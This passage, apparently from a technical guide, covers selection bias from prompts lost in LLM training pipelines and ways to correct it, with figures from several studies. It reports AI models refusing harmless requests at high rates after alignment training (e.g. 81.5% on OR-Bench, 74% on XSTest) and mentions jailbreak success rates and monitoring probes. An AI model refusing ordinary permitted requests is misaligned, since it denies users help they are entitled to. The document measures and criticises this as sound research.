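The audit's sampling error is about 7 percentage points for the lost prompts. Since those prompts make up only 14% of the pool, this adds about 1 point of uncertainty to the overall estimate:

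$$1.96 \times 0.14 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.47 \times 0.53}{200}} \approx 0.01$$

Grading 200 prompts from the whole pool without using the survivors' existing grades would give a margin of about 5 points.

The idea goes back to Morris Hansen and William Hurwitz, statisticians at the US Census Bureau. In 1946, they proposed mailing a questionnaire to a large sample, then sending interviewers to a random subsample of the people who had not replied. Mail was cheap and interviews were expensive, so they also worked out how to combine the two for a given level of precision. Similarly, grading surviving prompts automatically is cheap, while having people grade lost prompts is expensive.

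The developer could sample some lost prompts at a higher rate, such as those about assisted dying, and then weight each grade by the inverse of its prompt's chance of selection. This is safer than weighting the surviving prompts because the developer sets the selection probabilities and knows them exactly. Dong and colleagues' method chooses these probabilities to get the most precise estimate for a given budget. They also show that some true labels are essential, because an estimate based only on cheap preferences between AI outputs may not approach the right answer even as the data grow. So even if an AI judge graded all 1,400 answers, people would still have to grade some of them to correct its mistakes.

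Prompts that dropped out because annotators disagreed are the hardest to audit, since new graders may well disagree too. The developer then has to define success in a way that allows for disagreement, such as the share of graders who find an answer acceptable.

### When nobody can grade the missing cases

Some missing outcomes, such as whether a user was satisfied, are known only to the user. Most users never leave a rating, and hired graders can only guess. Selection models and shadow variables can help, though both require assumptions.

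James Heckman, an economist, described the best-known selection model in 1979. A classic use is estimating wages, which economists observe only for people who have jobs. One equation predicts whether a person has a job, and another predicts the wage. The model lets the unexplained parts of the two equations be correlated. If both parts follow a joint normal distribution, the average outcome among observed cases is

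$$E[y \mid x, \text{observed}] = x\beta + c\,\frac{\phi(s)}{\Phi(s)}$$

$x\beta$ is the average for everyone with features $x$, and $s$ is a score for how likely the outcome is to be observed. $\phi$ and $\Phi$ are the density and cumulative probability of the normal distribution. The fraction is large when the outcome is unlikely to be observed. $c$ measures how strongly observation depends on the unexplained part of the outcome. An analyst estimates $s$ from the first equation, adds the fraction as a predictor in the second, and then uses $x\beta$ alone to estimate the average for everyone.

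This correction is reliable only if the normal distribution is a good approximation and some variable affects whether the outcome is observed without affecting the outcome itself. Without such a variable, it depends almost entirely on the shape of the assumed distribution.

A chatbot company can create a suitable variable by showing a random group of users a reminder to rate the answer. Suppose 5% of users leave a rating without a reminder, and 40% of those ratings are positive. With a reminder, 20% leave a rating, and 55% are positive. If everyone who would rate without a reminder would also rate with one, the additional raters were positive 60% of the time:

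$$\frac{0.20 \times 0.55 - 0.05 \times 0.40}{0.15} = 0.60$$

The company would learn that unprompted ratings make its users look less satisfied than they are. But 80% of users still left no rating, so any estimate of their satisfaction depends on the distribution the company assumes. The estimate is also valid only if the reminder doesn't annoy people enough to change their ratings.

### Shadow variables

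*Discussion of "Causal and counterfactual views of missing data models"* (2025) defines a shadow variable as one that is always recorded, predicts the outcome, and is unrelated to whether the outcome is missing, given the outcome itself and the other recorded features. Unlike the reminder, which affects whether users leave a rating but not their satisfaction, a shadow variable depends on their satisfaction and has no separate connection to whether they leave a rating.

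What the user does next could be one. Suppose that, in chats with ratings, 80% of satisfied users move on to a new subject, compared with 20% of dissatisfied users, most of whom ask the same question again. If these rates also apply to chats without ratings, and 62% of users in those chats move on, the share who are satisfied, $q$, satisfies

$$0.8\,q + 0.2\,(1-q) = 0.62$$

so $q$ is 0.7, even if most of the ratings are negative.

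Wei, Qu and Miao (2026), in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Missingness-Aware Policies in MDPs*, develop this idea for decisions made in sequence. One of their examples is a patient who skips a questionnaire about quality of life but whose later laboratory results are on record. They treat the patient's next recorded state as a shadow variable for the missing answer. Their method needs four conditions, which apply to a chatbot as follows:

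- **Exclusion:** among equally satisfied users with the same recorded features, those who leave ratings are no more or less likely to move on.
- **Relevance:** satisfaction affects whether users move on.
- **Positivity:** users at every level of satisfaction have some chance of leaving a rating.
- **Completeness:** the next message varies enough to distinguish all the levels of satisfaction. For a five-point scale, it would have to fall into at least five categories.

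Exclusion is probably the hardest condition to satisfy, because talkative users may be more likely both to leave a rating and to continue the same conversation. The company could record how active each user is, but it cannot confirm from the ratings alone that this is enough.

A weak relationship between the shadow variable and the outcome also makes the estimate imprecise. If 52% of satisfied users and 48% of dissatisfied users moved on, an error of one percentage point in the overall share who moved on would change the estimate of satisfaction by 25 points. If the shares were 80% and 20%, the same error would change it by less than 2 points. Bücker tested this in simulations with 8,000 observations, computing 95% confidence sets for how strongly missingness depended on the outcome. When the shadow variable had a correlation of 0.5 with the unexplained part of the outcome, 88.5% of the sets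 had both an upper and a lower limit, compared with only 6.8% when the correlation was 0.05.

Bücker also proves that if a selector scores cases to predict the outcome, any feature that improves the score also affects selection, so it cannot be a shadow variable. This rules out many of the obvious candidates in a training pipeline. An earlier study of the German bank had used the number of months at the current address as a shadow variable, but this feature barely predicted repayment, though it also had little effect on acceptance. In 1.8 million applications to the lender Lending Club, all six features failed the exclusion test. The credit score was about five times more important for acceptance than for repayment.

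A reward model that selects answers by predicted quality is the same kind of selector. Bücker suggests looking for features that affect the outcome in a way the selector cannot use, such as a threshold effect that a linear score misses. This seems unlikely to work when the filter is a large language model that reads the whole prompt. The user's later behavior is more promising because the filter may not have access to it.

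*AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* uses measurements from language models as shadow variables and estimates a range instead of a single value. In one comparison, the average range was 0.23 wide with a shadow variable and 2.05 without one. But the paper reports a trade-off between relevance and exclusion, which a developer would have to check for its own measurements.

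### Weights in training

A developer can use the same weights to train a model, counting the error on each contested survivor twice. If the dropped prompts are missing at random, the weighted training objective matches the objective for the whole pool on average. But the model has to learn from the survivors how to answer similar prompts, whereas an evaluation only uses them to estimate its success on those prompts. Counting 1,000 answers twice gives the model no new answers to learn from, and the model may memorize some of the 1,000. A large model may also be able to fit nearly all its training examples, in which case the weights could make less difference than expected.

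Wrong weights are also harder to correct in training, where fixing one may require another training run. In an evaluation, the developer can recalculate the average in seconds. Giving a bad answer a weight of 20 in training pushes the model to imitate it 20 times as strongly as a weight of 1 would.

### Learning from sparse user feedback

Chatbot ratings are a practical test of these methods. In *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) simulated ratings for answers in UltraFeedback. They counted GPT-4 scores of 7 or more out of 10 as satisfactory, which made the true success rate 0.625. They grouped the prompts by topic and made dissatisfied users up to ten times as likely as satisfied ones to leave a rating.

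| Method | Estimated success rate |
|---|---|
| Average of the ratings | 0.262 |
| Weighting by topic | 0.379 |
| Model with one pair of response rates for all topics | 0.847 |
| Model with weak assumptions about each topic's response rates | 0.300 |
| Model with informed assumptions about each topic's response rates | 0.548 |
| Truth | 0.625 |

Weighting by topic corrects for topics on which people rarely leave ratings, but not for dissatisfied users leaving more ratings within each topic. When Morandi and Viswanathan removed the second bias, the error from weighting by topic was only 0.002.

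The most accurate model assumed that about 7% of satisfied users leave a rating and that dissatisfied users are about 2.5 times as likely to do so, but allowed both figures to vary. Its 95% interval was wide, from 0.376 to 0.720, but it contained the true value in all 50 simulations. A simpler model had much narrower intervals, none of which contained the true value. When satisfied and dissatisfied users were equally likely to leave ratings, the first model was off by 0.125 because it corrected for a bias that did not exist.

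These results probably overstate how well the method would work in practice. In the simulation, satisfied users' response rates ranged from 2% to 12%, but they averaged exactly the 7% that the model assumed. Morandi and Viswanathan say operators can read the necessary figures from their feedback data without knowing which answers were good, but different response rates can produce identical data. Suppose 5% of answers get a thumbs-up and 5% get a thumbs-down. Half the users might be satisfied, with 10% of each group leaving a rating, or 80% might be satisfied, with 6.25% of them and 25% of dissatisfied users leaving a rating. To choose between these explanations, the operator needs outside information, such as a survey of randomly selected users.

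Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, use feedback to train a reward model. Their feedback consists of actions such as copying an answer. A copied answer is probably good, but an uncopied one could be bad, or the user could have read it with satisfaction and left. Their method, ImplicitRM, estimates the chance $g$ that a user liked an answer and the chance $t$ that the user would act on liking it. The chance that a user liked an uncopied answer is then

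$$\frac{g\,(1-t)}{1-g\,t}$$

Suppose $g$ is 0.8. In casual conversation, where $t$ might be 0.1, there is a 78% chance that the user liked an uncopied answer. For a factual question with $t$ at 0.9, the chance is 29%. The reward model trains on these probabilities instead of treating every uncopied answer as bad.

The researchers simulated copying in three labeled datasets and measured how much of the variation in the true labels each reward model explained ($R^2$, where 1 is perfect).

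| Training method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat every uncopied answer as bad | 0.118 | 0.146 | 0.554 |
| Inverse-probability weighting | 0.055 | 0.148 | 0.591 |
| Best of the other methods | 0.279 | 0.475 | 0.754 |
| ImplicitRM | 0.311 | 0.521 | 0.787 |

Plain weighting helped on PKU-SafeRLHF, made almost no difference on UltraFeedback and did worse than no correction on HelpSteer. It still treated uncopied answers as bad, which put it at a disadvantage. After safety training with the reward models, Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.926 on the HarmBench safety test with ImplicitRM, 0.906 with the best alternative and 0.838 with no correction.

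ImplicitRM also has an identification problem. The feedback data show only how often users copy answers, which depends on $g$ multiplied by $t$. If 8% of users copy an answer, 80% might like it and 10% of those might copy it, or 10% might like it and 80% of those might copy it. The proof that ImplicitRM is unbiased assumes that its estimates of the group probabilities are correct. ImplicitRM can do well in simulations on these datasets, but a developer should check its estimates against some direct ratings before relying on them.

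Real feedback also has problems that neither simulation includes. Nie and colleagues found that reward models trained on Meta's user signals gave too much weight to the user's mood earlier in the conversation and too little to the quality of the latest answer. Correcting for who leaves feedback would not fix this, because the model would still learn to predict the wrong thing.

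## When missing prompts weaken the model, and when removing them helps

A model can do well on kinds of prompts that its training data left out. The developers of Apertus 1.5, a 2026 update of the open Swiss model, ran its preference training on text alone, with "thinking" mode, in which the model reasons before it answers, switched off. *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) reports that this stage still raised scores in thinking mode, by 4.2 points for the 8-billion-parameter (8B) model and 6.6 for the 70B model. Most image skills improved too, but the score for drawing a box around an object that the user describes fell by about 17 points. The models still found the object but drew the box too loosely.

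Thinking and images were both coverage gaps in that stage, but only one image skill clearly became a blind spot. The developers had to test for this because they could not have predicted it from a list of missing prompts.

### The matched experiment

A simple test is to train one model on all the data and another without one kind of prompt. However, the second model then has less data, which could lower its scores whatever the missing prompts were about. A matched experiment keeps the amount of data equal:

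1. Choose a kind of prompt, such as questions about assisted dying, and count its training examples. Suppose there are 300.
2. Train one copy of the model without those 300 examples.
3. Train another copy without 300 examples drawn at random from the rest of the data.
4. Repeat both with several random seeds, because two training runs on the same data also give slightly different models.
5. Test every copy on assisted dying, on neighboring subjects and on everything else.

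If the examples differ a lot in length, the developer should also match the number of tokens. Subjects close to assisted dying might include living wills and pain relief for the dying. A model that has never seen a good answer about assisted dying might mistake a question about a living will for a request for help with suicide.

Suppose the results are as follows, and the test set contains the three groups in the shares shown.

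| Test prompts | Share of test set | Success after random removal | Success after removing assisted dying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assisted dying | 3% | 62% | 41% |
| Neighboring subjects | 5% | 71% | 66% |
| Everything else | 92% | 84% | 85% |
| All | 100% | 82.7% | 82.7% |

The overall scores are equal, even though the second copy is 21 points worse on assisted dying. To measure a difference like this, the developer needs enough test prompts of the missing kind. The margin of error on the 21-point difference is about 7 points with 400 questions about assisted dying and about 19 points with 50.

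The experiment also requires training examples of the kind in question, so a developer can't run it on a subject that the pipeline lost completely. The developer would first have to obtain some answers on that subject, then add them to one copy's data and an equal number of ordinary examples to the other's.

### Why a filtered test set hides the damage

Developers often make a test set by holding out part of their data after filtering. In the example, the filtered test set would contain no questions about assisted dying. The copy trained without those questions would therefore score slightly higher (84.0%) than the copy trained with them (83.3%), despite its blind spot.

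Public benchmarks can have the same problem by coincidence. For *Nemotron-CrossThink*, Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2025) prepared questions on many subjects for reinforcement learning and discarded open-ended questions with answers longer than ten words, because a simple rule could not check those answers. Their benchmarks also ask for a multiple-choice option or a short final answer. If losing the longer answers made the model worse at explaining history or law, these benchmarks would probably not show it.

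To avoid this, the developer should set test prompts aside before the first filter runs and have people grade the answers that no program can check.

### What happens when a kind is missing

In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) tested whether it would help to remove proof problems from a dataset of 114,000 reasoning problems, most of them mathematical. Their checker could not verify proofs reliably, but the average score of a 7B model fell when the proof problems were removed.

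| Benchmarks | With proofs | Without proofs |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | 21.8 | 15.2 |
| Mathematics | 62.0 | 60.4 |
| Science | 41.9 | 44.2 |
| Average of all eight | 41.9 | 39.4 |

The paper's caption gives the average loss as 5.6 points, but its scores show a loss of 2.5. The subject scores also give the lower figure. The 2.5-point loss has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so it could be due to chance. Nearly all the loss came from programming, while science scores rose.

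This is weak evidence of a blind spot. Guha and colleagues do not describe replacing the proofs with other problems, so the model may have done worse partly because it had less training data. None of the benchmarks requires a proof either, so they did not test the model on the kind of problem they had removed.

Another of their experiments did control for size. They generated 63,200 answers to mathematics questions, then drew 31,600 from those that passed a filter and, for comparison, 31,600 without filtering. Removing answers with long paragraphs barely changed the mathematics score (64.5, compared with 64.8), but the programming score fell from 14.9 to 5.7, which a developer who tested only mathematics would have missed.

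A gap can also have different effects depending on what remains in the training data. Akter and colleagues trained separate copies of Qwen2.5-7B on one dataset each, for 250 steps. These are some of their results:

| Training data | MATH-500 | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.3 | 74.2 | 45.0 | 31.8 |
| NuminaMath | 76.2 | 72.9 | 52.1 | 33.8 |
| Synthetic mathematics | 77.2 | 54.0 | 28.1 | 18.7 |
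| MMLU training questions | 22.0 | 69.8 | 38.5 | 32.8 |

NuminaMath and the synthetic set both consist of mathematics, while the last three benchmarks cover other subjects. Training on NuminaMath raised two of those three scores, but training on the synthetic set lowered all three by at least 13 points. So knowing that a dataset has no law or biology questions is not enough to predict how a model trained on it will handle them. Including a kind of prompt doesn't guarantee improvement either, since training on MMLU questions lowered the MMLU score.

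The best mixture combined mathematics with other subjects at a ratio of one to two. On average, mixing subjects beat training on mathematics alone by 1.61%, a small gain for a large increase in coverage.

Results from a small model may not apply to a larger one. Guha and colleagues' 7B model scored 45.0 when trained on data that included unverified solutions and 41.9 when trained on verified data. The order reversed for a 32B model, which scored 62.1 with the unverified data and 64.5 with the verified data. A developer who runs the matched experiment on a small model to save money should repeat the most important comparisons at full size.

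Apertus 1.5 has a clearer gap, although its developers found it without a matched experiment. Its demonstrations included conversations in which the model reasons and others in which it calls a software tool, but none in which it does both. The developers also left tool-use prompts out of reinforcement learning. When Xu and colleagues forced the finished models to reason first, the models stopped calling tools. A retention table with separate rows for reasoning and tools would have shown no gap, because only the combination was missing.

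The developers also anticipated that a model might never learn to ignore tools if it saw them only in conversations that used them. They therefore added tool descriptions to 131,557 conversations that did not need a tool. On a test where none of the available tools fits the request, the 8B model correctly declined to call one 69.6% of the time, up from 36.3% for Apertus 1.0. Much else changed between the two versions, so the added descriptions may not explain all of the improvement.

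### Which kinds can stand in for each other

In *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, Checkervarty (2026) varied coverage much more systematically, but with probes instead of full models. A probe is a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations without changing the model. Probes need little compute, and developers can use them to monitor conversations.

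Checkervarty trained probes to recognize whether a situation is high-stakes, whether an answer could harm someone, and whether an answer follows the user's instruction. Each category covered four to six kinds of conversation. Those for instruction-following included conversations where the model refused needlessly and ones where the user supplied a new document but the model kept relying on the old one.

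For each kind, Checkervarty compared a probe trained on the whole mixture with one trained on everything except that kind. The table shows how much of the improvement on the missing kind remained. The study used conversations written by language models and examples from existing datasets.

| What the probe detects | Generated conversations | Existing datasets |
|---|---|---|
| High-stakes situations | 95% | 95% |
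| Harmful answers | 90% | 76% |
| Following instructions | about 67% | 51% |

Different kinds of high-stakes examples could therefore mostly substitute for each other. A probe trained on chatbot conversations and doctors' dialogues could also recognize high stakes in medical notes. Examples of instruction-following transferred less well, so leaving out one kind reduced the probe's performance much more.

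The difference was not mainly due to difficulty, because a probe needed about 7 to 17 examples of a kind to make half of its eventual improvement on that kind, whichever of the three things it was detecting. When it trained on a mixture of kinds, the typical number was 22 for high-stakes situations and for harmful answers, but 164 for instruction-following. Checkervarty attributes most of that gap to poor transfer between kinds, with a share of 79% in the generated data and 66% in the existing datasets.

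A probe is only a rough approximation of alignment training. It learns one simple rule for reading features the language model already has, whereas alignment training changes the model and has to teach it what to write. A model might recognize a question about assisted dying as sensitive and still be unable to answer it well. Three categories are also too few to show which subjects transfer in general.

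Probes could still help a developer decide where to run the more expensive matched experiment. The developer could train a probe on one kind of sensitive prompt and test it on the others. If the probe fails on questions about assisted dying, other sensitive prompts may be a poor substitute for them in training, and the matched experiment would be worth running.

### When removing prompts helps

There is also good evidence that removing prompts can improve a model. Guha and colleagues compared ways of choosing questions for datasets of a fixed size, 31,600 examples. For programming, the best method was to keep the questions that a language model rated hardest, which beat a random choice by about 6% on average. For mathematics, keeping the questions to which a model wrote the longest answers gave a gain of about 4%. Akter and colleagues similarly removed questions that a smaller model could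 solve, which raised the average accuracy of a 32B model by 2.15%.

Their benchmarks included some questions of the kinds they removed. MATH-500, for example, has both easy and hard problems, so a model that had become worse at easy problems would probably have scored lower. These results are therefore reasonable evidence that dropping easy problems is safe in mathematics. They also fit DART-Math's gains from including more answers to hard questions.

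The evidence for dropping whole sources is less convincing. Guha and colleagues ranked sources of programming questions by how well a model trained on each one scored, then combined the top 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16. The top 2 gave an average score of 41.3, compared with 36.4 for the top 16. But the ranking and the final comparison used the same benchmarks, and the programming ones are mostly competition problems. A source full of everyday debugging questions could rank low for that reason alone. The four held-out benchmarks covered much the same subjects, so they could not correct for this.

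For preference comparisons, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, raised the average win rate by 13.58% while training on only 50% to 64% of the data. A win rate is the share of prompts on which a judge prefers the model's answer to another model's. The method starts from the *influence* of each comparison $d$, which the researchers approximate as

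$$\text{influence}(d) \approx \nabla L_{\text{val}} \cdot \nabla \ell(d)$$

Here $\nabla \ell(d)$ is the gradient of the training loss for that comparison, and $\nabla L_{\text{val}}$ is the average gradient over a separate validation set. The influence is positive if a small training step on $d$ would also reduce the loss on the validation set.

One study sorted 5,000 comparisons from UltraFeedback into thirds by influence and continued training two small models on each third. Training on the lowest third made the models worse at telling preferred answers from rejected ones. Training on the highest third made them overfit, and the middle third worked best. Computing exact influence took about ten hours for a model with only a billion parameters, so the final method uses two scores that correlate with it and take less computation.

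This method depends heavily on the validation set. If the set contains nothing about assisted dying, training on a good comparison on that subject may do little to reduce the validation loss. The comparison would have low influence, and the method might discard it as noise. The resulting gap would hardly change a win rate measured over general prompts. Before adopting such a method, a developer should tabulate the removed comparisons by subject and test the model on the subjects that lost the most comparisons.

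Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, recommend a very different selection. In direct preference optimization (DPO), the model being trained implicitly assigns a reward to each answer. If the preferred answer's reward exceeds the other's by $\Delta$, DPO multiplies that comparison's gradient by a factor proportional to

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{\Delta}}$$

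This is 0.5 when the rewards are equal and about 0.05 when $\Delta$ is 3, so the model learns little from comparisons that are already easy for it. A separate, already aligned model calculates $\Delta$, and only the 10% of comparisons with the smallest values are kept. Models trained on that tenth beat those trained on all the data in more than 67.5% of cases.

The smallest values of $\Delta$ are negative, where the selecting model ranks the answer the annotator rejected above the one they chose. Some of these labels will be mistakes. Others may come from contested prompts, which this rule would keep but an agreement filter would often drop.

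The two methods seem to conflict. Zhang and colleagues found that comparisons with a small $\Delta$ tend to have low influence, and that the lowest-influence third harmed their models. The conflict may arise because the right choice depends on the model. Qi and colleagues use a separate model to choose the data and report that their method works with several selectors. Zhang and colleagues score the data with the model they are training, because they found that a comparison can help one model and harm another. Developers should therefore be wary of permanently deleting comparisons just because they were unhelpful to one model.

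Both methods also rank the whole dataset together, as in Lambert's example, where the top-ranked answers included none for one prompt. A safer version would rank comparisons within each subject and keep a minimum number from each. The developer could then discard poor examples without losing entire subjects.

### Testing both sides of a boundary

A model can improve on harmful requests by refusing more of everything, so refusals need to be tested on both harmful and harmless requests. OR-Bench contains harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Xu and colleagues measured how often Apertus 1.5 refused prompts from OR-Bench's hard subset after supervised training on demonstrations and again after alignment.

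| Model | After demonstrations | After alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 3.6% | 81.5% |
| Apertus 1.5 70B | 2.9% | 67.6% |

Some of these prompts are reasonable to refuse, so the final figures overstate the problem. But the prompts were the same before and after, and the increase is very large.

The preference stage raised the average safety score by 3.9 points for the 8B model and 5.4 for the 70B model, and the average over all development benchmarks also rose at both sizes. The released 8B model complied with only 1.3% of direct harmful requests on HarmBench. A developer who looked only at these results would have missed that the same model refused many harmless requests and complied with 31.5% of harmful requests disguised with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training.

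Most of the increase in refusals happened during DPO. For the 70B model, the rate had already reached 24.7% after reinforcement learning, which mainly used prompts about mathematics, programming, reasoning and following instructions. Xu and colleagues do not attribute the increase to missing prompts. Earlier in training, they had tried to prevent over-refusal by rewriting the safety dataset's answers that refused benign requests.

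The developers could test whether missing prompts played a part by repeating DPO twice, once with a few thousand harmless look-alikes added and once with the same number of ordinary prompts. If refusals on OR-Bench rose equally in both runs, a shortage of look-alikes would be an unlikely cause, and they could examine the judge or the training settings instead. They should also test both models on harmful requests, since the added prompts might make a model too willing to answer. Pairs of similar harmful and harmless prompts are useful for this.

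### Finding refusals that nobody thought to test

All of these tests require the developer to name the missing kind of prompt in advance. An automated search can suggest kinds nobody had listed. In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) built a system that searches for subjects a model refuses to discuss. They first tried it on an 8B version of Tülu 3, whose public safety data cover 36 topics the model was supposed to refuse.

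The search recovered 30 of the 36 topics, according to the paper's detailed results (31 in its abstract). A simpler method found 28. The search found every topic in categories such as privacy and malicious use, but missed some less obviously sensitive ones, including sharing a dream and asking for a recommendation. It may therefore be least reliable for the unexpected refusals that a developer most needs to find.

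The search by Rager and colleagues still found problems that a fixed test had missed. Perplexity had modified a version of DeepSeek's R1 to remove political censorship, and its own benchmark indicated that the censorship was gone. Rager and colleagues searched a quantized copy, which stores the model's weights less precisely to save memory, and found refusals that matched Chinese Communist Party positions. The full-precision model was robust. Developers should therefore test the version that people will use as well as the one that came out of training.

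A list of refused topics does not show why the model refuses them. The developer may have trained the model to refuse a topic, as with Tülu 3, or the model may have generalized too far from other refusals. The search also cannot find subjects that the model answers badly without refusing. But a developer with a loss record could check how many prompts on each refused topic its pipeline had dropped. If the developer never intended the model to refuse questions about assisted dying, and the pipeline had dropped all 300 prompts on that subject, it would be a good candidate for a matched experiment.

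## Obtaining answers for the lost prompts

Developers still have the text of most lost prompts, so to restore them they need an acceptable answer to each. If the model sometimes succeeds on a hard prompt by itself, giving it more tries works. Otherwise, the developer can show the model an instruction or a solution while it writes, borrow an answer from another prompt, or turn to a stronger model or a human expert. Any of these methods can put the prompt back into the training data, but the answer is not one the model would normally give, and it may teach the model something the developer did not intend.

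### Retrying a refusal or borrowing one

López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026), in *Safety for Whom?*, tried both retrying and borrowing. They wanted Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for political manipulation and propaganda but still answer factual questions about the same events. They generated just over 40,000 requests to refuse, using 38 personas, and had the model write the refusals itself:

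1. The pipeline adds an instruction to refuse to the prompt, and the model answers.
2. WildGuard, a guard model that can recognize refusals, checks the answer.
3. If the answer is a refusal, the pipeline removes the instruction and adds the prompt and answer to the training data.
4. Otherwise, the prompt drops out.

With one attempt per prompt, 8,009 of 40,293 prompts (19.88%) dropped out. *Escalate* gives each failed prompt another try with the same instruction, then up to two tries with a more forceful one. In a separate build of the dataset, this left only 79 prompts (0.20%) without a refusal. *Graft* gives each failed prompt a refusal that the model wrote for a different prompt. The borrowed refusal must share few words with its original prompt, so that it is neutral enough to fit elsewhere. Graft recovers every prompt and takes very little computing, but the training example no longer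 contains a response to the actual request.

López-Ávila and colleagues suggest that the lost prompts may be the hardest ones. They stored each prompt's subtopic, persona and target length, but they do not report the losses by any of these, so we can't tell what kinds of prompt dropped out. The totals don't settle the question either. If every prompt had the same 80% chance of passing on each try, four tries would lose

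$$0.1988^4 \approx 0.16\%$$

or about 63 prompts, which is close to the 79 that Escalate lost. Bad luck could therefore explain most of the original losses. The lost prompts could also have been harder, with the more forceful instruction making up the difference. The share that passed on the first retry, which used the original instruction, would help to distinguish these explanations, but the logs did not keep it.

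Some of the lost prompts may not have deserved a refusal. WildGuard checked the refusals in this dataset, but not whether the requests were harmful. In a related test set, one request that the model is supposed to refuse is for an argument that Pakistan should permanently disband its army, which many people would consider ordinary political opinion. If the model answered such a request despite an instruction to refuse, Escalate would treat the answer as a failure and push harder for a refusal. López-Ávila and colleagues acknowledge that which requests to refuse has to be decided for each deployment.

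### More refusals of harmful and harmless requests

The untrained model refused 9.47% of the target requests. After four epochs (passes through the data) of training on the Escalate refusals, it refused 84.75%, and its average rate of unsafe answers on three general safety benchmarks fell from 26.26% to 0.14%. But it also refused 185 (74%) of the 250 safe prompts in XSTest that resemble harmful ones, up from 5 (2%) before training.

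These figures compare a trained model with an untrained one, so they don't isolate the effect of recovering the lost prompts. Training on 40,000 refusals and no harmless prompts would probably cause a lot of over-refusal even if a fifth of the refusals were missing. A fairer experiment would train two copies of the model on the same data, plus the recovered prompts for one copy and an equal number of extra first-attempt prompts for the other.

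López-Ávila and colleagues do not claim a final ranking of the recovery methods, and their results for a second model support this caution. They trained both models on the refusals together with the same set of harmless prompts. After 12 epochs, these were the shares of target requests refused:

| Source of the recovered refusals | Qwen3-8B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Escalate | 84.2% | 54.4% |
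| Graft | 79.5% | 79.2% |

Escalate did slightly better with Qwen, and Graft did much better with the DeepSeek model. The difference for Qwen is small enough that it could be mostly chance, since changing the random seed moved this measure by up to 4 points in other runs.

### Adding harmless prompts

To reduce over-refusal, the researchers added harmless prompts with helpful answers, which they call compliance data. The answers first came from SafeChain, a dataset that a larger DeepSeek model wrote. When the researchers replaced these with answers that Qwen wrote itself and WildGuard checked, refusals on XSTest fell from 15.2% to 5.2% for models trained on the single-attempt refusals and from 25.2% to 4.4% for models trained on Graft's refusals. The replacement changed both which model wrote the answers and how they were checked, so either could have caused the improvement.

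Another remedy uses pairs of prompts on the same subject, one harmless and one harmful. In one pair, the harmless prompt asks what role the Australian Border Force played in the country's 2020 refugee policy, and the harmful one asks the model to argue that its enforcement was malicious. López-Ávila and colleagues added about 5,000 harmless prompts of this kind to the single-attempt data and tested the model on 1,539 new pairs. Refusals fell from 32.94% to 4.16% on the harmless prompts and from 91.88% to 87.72% on the harmful ones. The model therefore wrongly refused about 443 fewer harmless prompts and failed to refuse 64 more harmful ones. The same kind of data also helped the DeepSeek model, but it still refused 28.7% of the harmless prompts.

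The benefit was mostly local. In a comparison based on Graft's refusals, adding checked prompts of this kind left Qwen's XSTest refusals at 13.2%. Reducing over-refusal in general also had a cost, which is clearest from the results after 12 epochs, averaged over two seeds:

| Training data for Qwen3-8B | Target requests refused | Harmless prompts in pairs refused | Safe XSTest prompts refused | Unsafe answers on general benchmarks |
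|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escalate refusals only | 83.6% | 63.6% | 70.0% | 0.2% |
| Single-attempt refusals and Qwen's own helpful answers | 76.0% | 31.0% | 3.0% | 20.6% |
| Single-attempt refusals, SafeChain answers and harmless prompts from pairs | 74.8% | 1.8% | 9.0% | 19.0% |

When the training data included harmless prompts, the unsafe-answer rate was not far below the untrained model's 26.26%. Much of the apparent safety gain from training on political refusals alone may therefore have come from refusing almost anything that looked sensitive. The reported results for the two repairs come from models trained on single-attempt or Graft refusals, so we can't tell from them how far the same data would have reduced the 74% over-refusal after Escalate.

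A further set, FakeHarm, contains harmless prompts with alarming words, such as questions about liquidating assets. It reduced over-refusal too, but the paper is inconsistent about whether it raised or lowered the rate of unsafe answers. WildGuard rejected 1.3% of the generated FakeHarm prompts as harmful, and 3.5% of those with political metaphors. The pipeline then dropped 63 more because the model's answer was not judged helpful. Some of these are probably harmless prompts that the model wrongly refuses, which would make them especially useful for training.

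All of this evidence comes from one topic, political persuasion, and mainly from one model. The researchers built a similar dataset about religion but did not test it. They also kept no record of the lost prompts for the version of the data used in the single-attempt training runs. The 19.88% figure comes from a later rebuild.

### How an instruction changes the accepted answers

The single-attempt method is based on ThinkSafe, which Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) applied to general harmful requests. They also trained on harmless prompts that the model answered without an instruction. Their trained Qwen3-8B gave unsafe answers to an average of 5.6% of requests on the same three benchmarks and refused 1.2% of the safe XSTest prompts. A model can therefore be safe without refusing many harmless prompts, at least when it is trained on broader data.

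With Qwen3-8B, the pipeline lost only 0.16% of the harmful prompts. One reason may be that its guard model, Llama-Guard-3, accepted any safe answer, whether or not it was a refusal. The pipeline lost more prompts with other models, including 12.86% with the smallest DeepSeek model tested.

Lee and colleagues also tested sampling without the instruction. They sampled five answers to each prompt and kept the prompt only if all five were safe. If $a$ is the chance that one answer is safe, a prompt is kept with probability $a^5$, which is 77% when $a$ is 0.95 but only 3% when $a$ is 0.5. The kept prompts are therefore mostly ones the model already answers safely. Training on them slightly raised Qwen3-8B's combined measure of unsafe answers and over-refusal, from 19.6% to 21.3%, whereas training with ThinkSafe lowered it to 4.5%.

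An instruction to refuse raises the acceptance rate, but it can also change which acceptable answers the model writes. Suppose that, without help, a model refuses a harmful request 10% of the time. Two possible instructions each raise this to 90%:

| Answer | No instruction | Instruction A | Instruction B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal that explains why and offers an alternative | 6% | 54% | 9% |
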